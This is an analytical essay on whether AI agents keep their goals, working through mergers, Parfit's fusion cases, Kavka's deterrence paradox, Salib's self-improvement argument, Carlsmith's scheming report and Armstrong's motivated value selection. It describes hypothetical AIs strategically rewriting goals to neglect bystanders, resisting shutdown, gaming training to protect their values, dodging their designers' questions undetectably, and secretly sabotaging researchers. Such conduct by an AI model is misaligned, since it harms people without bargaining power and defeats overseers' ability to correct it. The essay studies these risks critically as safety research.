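Miller and colleagues suggest that when agents average their goals, there is some "conservation of preferences", because an AI reduces its weight on paperclips only if another AI adds some in return. This holds for the alliance but not for the surrender, in which the third AI gives up nothing. If the three AIs put weights of ½, ½ and −1 on paperclips, even an equal average of all three functions would give paperclips a weight of 0.

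### A clause that protects the first goal

Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip AI joined the alliance, it should have added a clause to its utility function that imposed a massive loss of utility for any later change that was worse by its original function. If it added such a clause every time it changed, it could change again only if the new function was better by every function it had ever had. In the example, the AI would compare 20 paperclips with none and refuse the third AI's demand.

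They expect such clauses to stop the weight on paperclips from falling to zero, even under fierce competition. The weight may still become very small, because the clause protects the expected number of paperclips, not the weight. By the end of their opening story, the AI gives paperclips only a small percentage of its weight but controls so much of the universe that it still makes an enormous number of them. An AI might also abandon a goal because it has fully achieved it, or because the goal turns out to make no sense. Their example of the second is an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then finds out that there is no heaven.

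#### Why the clause costs trust

The paperclip AI changed its goals so that the thumbtack AI would trust it, and a clause of this kind undoes part of that trust. One drawback, shown in the table, is that if the third AI appears, the clause leads to a war that leaves 20 thumbtacks, when surrender would have produced 90.

Miller and colleagues point to another. Later versions of the AI score best on the original function if they do whatever makes the most paperclips, so the AI might also limit their freedom to add protective clauses. Suppose the AI later cuts the weight on thumbtacks from a half to a quarter in a deal that produces more of both items. Without a clause protecting the half-and-half function, the next change could remove thumbtacks altogether, as long as it was better by both the original function and the current one. The thumbtack AI can foresee this, so it will put less trust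 in its partner's new goal of making thumbtacks.

The two AIs could give each other the same protection by adding a clause that neither will change again unless both original functions approve, but they may not want to. Suppose the third AI is certain to appear and is equally likely to hate paperclips or thumbtacks. Without the clause, each partner has an even chance of getting 90 of its favourite item or none, an average of 45. With it, each gets 20. Even partners as cautious as A and B would narrowly prefer to leave the clause out, since their expected utility is 4.74 without it (half of √90) and 4.47 with it (√20). An AI that has special reason to think strangers will hate its own goal would want the clause, but its partner would then have the most reason to refuse.

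These numbers are based on the third AI making its threat with or without the clause. If it can see the clause, it may not threaten agents that won't give in. A visible clause is therefore worth more than calculated here, unless the third AI has already committed to war.

#### Where to put the clause

If A merges completely, a clause in its own program protects nothing unless the successor inherits it. Putting the clause in A's utility function could hurt A's goal. Under the range-normalised sum, a penalty of −90 for forbidden changes would widen A's range, as the catastrophe did earlier, and A's goal would get about one unit. A would do better to negotiate the clause as a separate term of the merger that binds the successor whatever its utility function is.

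### Is the successor still A?

Bostrom suggests that for software, whether a goal survives a merger may be closely connected to whether the agent does. Advanced programs might swap memories, download skills and redesign their personalities, so bodies and memories would be a poor guide to which agent is which. He thinks it might be better for some purposes to tell such agents apart by their final goals, as "teleological threads", and continuity of goals might then be a key aspect of survival. Hudson similarly remarks that updating an agent's goal can be thought of as shutting the agent down and replacing it with another.

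By this standard, an honest merger partly preserves A, because the successor still values √x alongside B's function. If A first replaces √x with the 99-unit threshold, no part of the successor values √x. Yet that successor spends 99 units on A's goal, compared with 50 after an honest merger.

The difference matters if the successor gains resources. Suppose it acquires another 200 units and has 300 to divide. The honest successor gives A's goal 150, worth 12.25 under √x. The other successor still gives it 99, worth 9.95, and gives the rest to B's goal. A therefore does better by keeping its original function if it expects the successor to end up with more than 198 units.

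In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up can seem to remember both lives. Compatible desires survive together, so if one person wanted to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person wants to visit both. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel out. If one person hated red hair and always voted Labour, and the other loved red hair and always voted Conservative, the new person is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

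Parfit argues that when two people fuse into one, the result is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and concludes that what matters in survival can come in degrees. He adds that many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would regard such a change as death. Merging two agents into one that pursues a weighted sum of their goals resembles this fusion, although the goals needn't weaken each other unless they compete for the same resources.

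Parfit also distinguishes connectedness from continuity. Two selves are connected if there are direct links between them, such as a memory or a lasting trait. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping links joins them, even if they have no direct link. In the story of the three AIs, the half-and-half function shares the goal of making paperclips with the first function and the goal of making thumbtacks with the last, but the first and last functions have no goal in common. So in terms of goals, the AI that hates paperclips is continuous with the one that wanted them but not connected to it, although it may still remember having wanted them. Parfit thinks connectedness matters more than continuity.

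None of this affects A's decision, because √x depends only on the units spent on A's goal. But an agent could also care about its own continuation. Parfit's Russian tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Bostrom's exceptions include agents that care about their own goals in this way. In those cases the preference is a reason to change goals, but it can equally be a reason to keep them. If A placed an extra value of 3 on having a successor that still held √x, an honest merger would be worth 10.07 to it, above the threshold of 9.95, so A would keep its goals.

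## What this means for the claim that stable goals keep an agent safe

People who worry about powerful AI can take some comfort from the argument that agents keep their goals, because an AI given good goals will have its own reason to protect those goals. Bostrom called this point elementary in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. A superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal likewise won't deliberately get rid of it. Bostrom took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. The reasoning needn't apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal.

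Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The agent's goals are benign.
2. It judges every change to itself, including a change of goals, by the goals it has now.
3. Replacing its goals with more harmful ones would lead to worse results by the goals it has now.
4. So it will reject any change towards harmful goals.

The claim that harmful goals would lead to worse results is easy to overlook because it is so obvious for an agent on its own, such as Gandhi with his pill. Bostrom stated it as a condition when he argued that an agent won't switch from wanting X to wanting Y if it thinks the switch would make X less likely. He said only that such a switch will "generally" be irrational.

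A merger can make the claim that stable goals keep an agent safe false. The agent still judges everything by its original goals, but adopting different goals before the merger may serve the original ones better, and the new goals may give less protection to people whom the original ones protected.

### An agent that stops caring about bystanders

Suppose A wants to build a telescope on a mountain (weight 0.6) and to spare the people who live in the valley below (0.4). B wants to keep the summit bare (0.7) and to dig a mine in the valley (0.3). The merged agent will maximise the sum of A's and B's utility functions.

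The builder requires each agent's weights to add up to 1. Otherwise, A could double both of its weights and get everything it wanted without caring any less about the bystanders.

If A keeps its original weights, the successor leaves the summit bare, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but spares the bystanders, so A gets 0.4. If A instead adopts weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the successor builds the telescope. As long as the mine does no harm, it also spares the bystanders and A gets 1, because nothing counts against sparing them.

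Suppose B's mine would poison the valley's water, so the successor can't both dig it and spare the bystanders. A's original weight of 0.4 on the bystanders outweighs B's 0.3 on the mine, but its weight of 0.1 after modification doesn't.

| A's weights (telescope, bystanders) | If the mine is harmless | Value to A | If the mine poisons the valley | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 (no change) | bare summit, mine, bystanders spared | 0.4 | bare summit, no mine, bystanders spared | 0.4 |
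| 0.9, 0.1 | telescope, mine, bystanders spared | 1 | telescope, mine, bystanders harmed | 0.6 |

The values in the table use A's original weights, and by those weights the change is better in both cases, so A doesn't need to find out whether the mine is harmful. If the chance of harm is s, changing is worth 1 − 0.4s to A, which is always more than 0.4.

A more moderate change wouldn't protect the bystanders. To get the telescope, A must give it a weight of more than 0.7, which leaves less than 0.3 for the bystanders, too little to stop a harmful mine. No function that runs from 0 to 1 could reliably get A the telescope and also protect the bystanders when the mine is harmful. B's worst outcome is a telescope without a mine and its best is a bare summit with a mine, so A's function can at most make the totals for those two outcomes equal.

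#### Was A ever benign?

Designers who tested A by itself would find it harmless, because A has no interest in a mine and on its own would build the telescope and spare everyone. One could object that A's goals were never benign, because they rank a telescope above people's lives, but A's behaviour would not show this before it met B.

Agents that put the bystanders first can have the same incentive. Let a be A's original weight on the bystanders, with the rest on the telescope. If a is above 0.3, keeping its goals is worth a and changing them is worth 1 − a·s, so A changes them if s is below (1 − a)/a.

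| A's original weight on the bystanders | A changes its goals if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

An agent acting alone with the same weights might also accept an 11% risk to the bystanders for a telescope. But it would still care about them afterwards. It would give up something worth 0.2 to save them from a later flood, while a successor that gave them a weight of 0.1 would not. The paperclip AI that came to hate paperclips lost its first goal in a similar way, by using a function it had adopted for one decision to judge a later one.

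### Forbidden acts

A might treat some acts as forbidden, however much it would gain from them. Whether this protects the bystanders depends on what A's rule forbids. If the rule is only that A must not harm anyone, A can still change its weights, because editing a number in its own program harms nobody and A no longer exists by the time the successor digs the mine.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) found a similar gap in human ethics. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, he imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. But forming the intention will very probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody dies. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention has "autonomous effects", which occur whether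 or not anyone acts on it. A's adopted weights also have an autonomous effect, because they change the successor even if A never acts on them.

Kavka notes that someone who believes certain acts are always wrong could still accept his conclusion. To reject it, they would have to forbid something else, such as intending to do wrong, deliberately making oneself less virtuous, or intentionally risking an evil act. A's rule would similarly have to forbid A from making itself care less about the bystanders, as well as from harming them.

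The case for such a rule is stronger for A than for Kavka's nation, because the nation never carries out its threat if deterrence works. A adopts its new weights so that a successor will use them, so if the mine turns out to be harmful, the bystanders suffer even if the plan succeeds.

Kavka also argues that an agent can't form the deterrent intention while remaining both rational and good, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". This may be some protection against humans who want to acquire a useful bad intention, but not against A, because A can write in the new weights.

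If changing its goals is rational for A, a good agent might make the same change. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Devil's Bargains* that when an agent's ends are good, and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them ineffectively, the morally right act is also the instrumentally rational one. An agent with such ends might therefore conclude that it has a duty to change its goals before a merger. To resist that conclusion, it would need values about how it may pursue its ends as well as values about outcomes.

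Suppose A has a rule of the extended kind. If the rule forbids any risk to bystanders, A can hardly agree to a merger, since any successor might harm someone. If it allows small risks, A is again weighing the risk against the gain.

A rule against changing its goals could also make A more dangerous. Suppose B gives 0.5 to the bare summit and 0.5 to a mine that would poison the bystanders. With A's original weights, the successor builds the telescope, because A's 0.6 for it is more than 0.5, and digs the mine, because A's 0.4 for the bystanders is less than 0.5. A could prevent the poisoning only by raising the bystanders' weight above 0.5 before the merger, which the rule forbids.

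### An agent that values its own character

As with √x earlier, A might refuse to change because it cares about its own goals. Suppose it places an extra value on entering the merger with its concern for the bystanders intact. In the original example, changing gains A at most 0.6, so if the extra value is more than that, A will always refuse. If the extra value is 0.3, A will refuse when it knows the mine is harmful, because changing then gains it only 0.2, but it will change if it expects the mine to be harmless.

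People who refuse to do something distasteful for the greater good are sometimes accused of caring more about their own moral purity than about anyone else. That accusation would be fair against A when B weights its two goals equally, because A's attachment to its original weights is a reason to keep them even though the bystanders would be better off if it changed. In the original example, the same attachment protects the bystanders. Pride in one's character is therefore a useful safeguard only when the successor would treat the bystanders better if the agent stayed as it is.

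### An agent with no rivals

A single dominant agent has nobody to merge with, so the possibility of merging doesn't weaken the argument that stable goals keep it safe. Bostrom made his argument about friendly goals just after suggesting that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal.

But an AI may have to deal with others before it becomes dominant, and could change its goals then. Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to meet peers elsewhere in the universe eventually. It might then calculate that those peers would learn something about its utility function from how it had treated life on Earth.

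That could be good for life on Earth if the AI expected to meet peers that preferred partners who were kind to the weak. If it expected peers that wanted to get rid of biological life, it would have the opposite incentive. An AI that is dominant for now has no incentive to change only if it doesn't expect to need anyone's cooperation later.

Dominance also makes the argument's first step more important. If nobody can resist the agent, nobody can correct a mistake in its goals, and an agent will protect harmful goals as carefully as benign ones.

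### Strong and weak orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, designers can't expect an AI to acquire good goals simply by becoming more intelligent. Miller and colleagues find the thesis ambiguous and separate two versions:

- **Strong orthogonality:** In any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
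- **Weak orthogonality:** For more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

The telescope example contradicts the strong version of the claim but not the weak one. An unintelligent A might not realise that its weights will affect the merger, so it keeps them at 0.6 and 0.4. A more intelligent A works this out and changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. A highly intelligent A would therefore keep its original weights in a world without B, but not for long when B is present.

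Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such cases as exceptions to goal-content integrity, but they prefer to call them counterexamples to strong orthogonality because the AI's choice usually depends on how intelligent it is. A defender of orthogonality could answer that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones last. That seems right in the case of a merger, because A must already be intelligent while it still has its original weights to see the advantage of changing them and choose the change by its original function. The merger more directly refutes the assumption that such an agent will keep those weights.

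#### Does this make AI less dangerous?

Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk, although their opening story might seem to suggest otherwise. In the story, the programmers of a paperclip-making AI become afraid of it. To keep them from turning it off, the AI gives their desires half the weight in its utility function. It then realises that other people will also fear it, so it gives one third of the weight each to paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

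So an agent with harmful goals may also fail to keep them. But the AI in the story came to care about people because they could have turned it off. The people in the valley have no part in the merger between A and B. A gets nothing from B in return for caring about them, and it could use the weight it gives them to win the telescope instead. If agents change their goals to suit those they have to deal with, the changes help people with some bargaining power and may harm people with none.

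Weak orthogonality also leaves the familiar danger in place, because a paperclip maximiser without rivals can keep its goal. Even in the story, where things go fairly well for humanity, the AI uses resources for paperclips that could have given trillions of humans long and happy lives. Miller and colleagues are therefore right not to present their argument as reassuring.

### Would AIs refuse to improve themselves?

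Goal preservation is the basis of a more ambitious safety argument. Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so repeatedly, until nobody can control it. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (May 2024), arguing that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI as humans have, because the improved version might not share its goals.

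Salib begins with an AI that builds a better paperclip maker. If each is programmed to value only the paperclips it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor. It could try to avoid this by having both share a single objective, down to the same piece of running code. But an AI doesn't necessarily learn to want what its training rewards. The first AI might have been rewarded for making paperclips by bending metal and come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard the outcome as a disaster.

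This kind of mislearning has happened in experiments. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, even though the extra ones were useless.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

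- recognising the risk from a more capable AI
- improving itself
- making sure that an improved version shares its goals, which Salib calls alignment

Salib thinks AIs will probably gain three abilities in order of difficulty: understanding the risk of improving AI, improving AI, and solving alignment. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. AIs would therefore pause at roughly human level until they had solved alignment, and humans would have a chance to solve it first. He notes that GPT-4 could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine learning research. That no longer describes the leading models, but his prediction is about what AIs would choose for themselves, so a model that helps with such research because its developer tells it to doesn't test the prediction.

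#### The merger as a test case

Salib's AI and A both estimate how well a particular successor would serve their present goals. But Salib's AI compares an unpredictable successor with staying as it is, and an agent facing a merger may not be able to stay as it is.

Suppose A controls 50 units, worth 7.07 by its old function, √x. By improving itself, it could raise this to 100 units, worth 10. But with probability m, the improved A will have unrelated goals and spend nothing on the original goals. Improving is better only if 10(1 − m) is more than 7.07, so A refuses to improve itself if m is above about 29%.

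Now suppose B has already improved itself and the two will merge. A's goal will get 20 units, worth 4.47, if A stays as it is, and 50 units, worth 7.07, if A improves successfully. A will therefore improve itself as long as m is below about 37%. A's goals and its method of judging are the same as before, but it accepts a larger risk of losing those goals because B's improvement has made not improving a worse option for A.

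Salib recognises that competition could push AIs into improving themselves even if none of them wanted to. He answers that AIs may cooperate better than humans, partly because they could show each other their code. There might also be only a few of them, or they might be copies that could predict each other's plans.

Salib's idea that AIs could show each other their code fits badly with the rest of his argument. He says AIs fear self-improvement because their real goals are hidden among billions of numbers that even they can't interpret. If so, showing another AI the code won't reveal much about those goals. He accepts in a footnote that this may be a hard problem. But if AIs learned to read each other's goals, they would probably also have made progress on aligning improved versions of themselves, which would weaken one of their main reasons for not self-improving. Readable goals could also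 be combined in a merger, which would give A its incentive to change its goals beforehand.

If Salib is right, AIs that can't interpret their own goals would be as wary of merging as of self-improvement, since they couldn't check what the joint successor would want. That might delay the problem facing A and B until somebody solved alignment, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

AIs that refused to improve themselves would not necessarily be harmless either. Salib suggests that they might secretly prevent humans from building better AIs by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from superintelligence, but the AIs would still be protecting their own goals by deceiving and sabotaging the people who made them.

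### Goals that training can alter

An AI may also have to accept changes to its goals because its developers are still training it. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines whether a model could protect its goals by performing well in training, so that training would not alter them. He doubts that this would keep them completely fixed. He imagines an altruist who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to good stacking. By the end, the altruist might care a great deal about bricks.

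A model might still accept some change to its goals. A paperclip maximiser might tolerate becoming an agent that wants only blue paperclips, since it would still make paperclips even if it had to spend some resources on paint. If the altruist was already trapped in the desert, stacking bricks well might be better than a doomed attempt to escape, which could lead the machine to alter the altruist's values even more. Agent A likewise merges because it compares the merger with its available alternatives.

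In artificial tests, some language models have acted to protect their existing values and others have not.

### Agents that are still learning their goals

The safety argument assumes that the agent already has definite goals by which to judge a change. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that a superintelligence with complex goals would have to learn what they were. He points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never clip paper because the AI has used up all the paper and all the people.

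Learning a final goal is puzzling, because learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the agent used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence. The agent looks for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, and it can revise any of them. For example, if one version of its goal both required and prohibited tiny paperclips, it would have to revise that version.

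Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. A coherent agent has to plan together with its future selves. For software that can be copied and altered, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. The same is true of its past, so the agent should see its human designers as earlier stages in the pursuit of the same goal, and use what they wanted to work out what it wants. They wanted paperclips that people could use. Since the designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, the agent would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

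Petersen gives this about a 30% chance of being right, because each step is plausible but all of them have to hold. The step from learning about other people's goals to giving those goals weight seems especially uncertain. An agent could understand why its designers wanted usable paperclips and still settle on a coherent goal that ignored what they wanted. Petersen mentions the objection that someone could be perfectly coherent and want to maximise suffering.

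He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, and A's goals are that simple. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that A would spare the bystanders. Separately, if an agent is still learning, the prospect of a merger may affect what it is willing to learn.

#### Avoiding the question

An agent that already has some values may try to influence which values it learns next. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. The agent could do this without rewriting any code, for example by choosing whom to ask about right and wrong, asking when people are tired, or using leading questions.

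In Armstrong's main example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which to value. Suppose it has worked out that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and make one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still think the two values equally likely and will cause three deaths, for a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

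The mistake is that the agent knows what it would learn but hasn't changed its values to match. Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(u is correct) after a ] = P(u is correct) now

An agent that satisfies this condition can't take any action that it expects to make a particular set of values seem more or less correct. If it expects to hear "cake", it must already value only cake.

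The condition also has to hold when the agent supposes some other fact is true. Otherwise, an agent that didn't know which option was easier might avoid hearing that the right option is the harder one. Hearing this would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, even though it would learn nothing about cake or death in general. Armstrong says that an agent satisfying the full condition won't avoid learning about its values as long as the learning takes no time or resources, but he isn't sure how to build one.

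Learning can put an agent at a disadvantage in a merger, even if asking uses no resources, because the builder uses whatever values the agent has at the time. Suppose A's designers meant it to give the bystanders a weight of either 0.4 or 0.1, with the rest on the telescope, and A considers both equally likely. It expects a truthful answer if it asks, so it satisfies Armstrong's condition. If it merges without asking, it brings the average weights, 0.75 for the telescope and 0.25 for the bystanders. B has its original weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

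| What A does | Value if the mine is harmless | Value if the mine poisons the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and the answer is 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asks, and the answer is 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average if it asks | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't ask | 1 | 0.75 |

In both cases, A does better by not asking. An average weight of 0.75 is enough to win the telescope, and asking would risk an answer that lost it. If the mine is harmful, asking the designers would have had an even chance of saving the people in the valley.

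This would be hard for B or the designers to detect, because A hasn't adopted any goals strategically and its records would show only honest uncertainty. The designers could prevent it by answering the question before A learned of the merger, if they knew the question needed an answer.

Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed, because a correction to its utility compensates it for the change, much like the correction for A's button. In a footnote, he notes that other agents can penalise any agent for having or lacking particular motivations, and calls this a general problem rather than a flaw in his design. B's merger with A imposes this kind of penalty, because A loses its telescope if it gives the bystanders a weight of 0.4.
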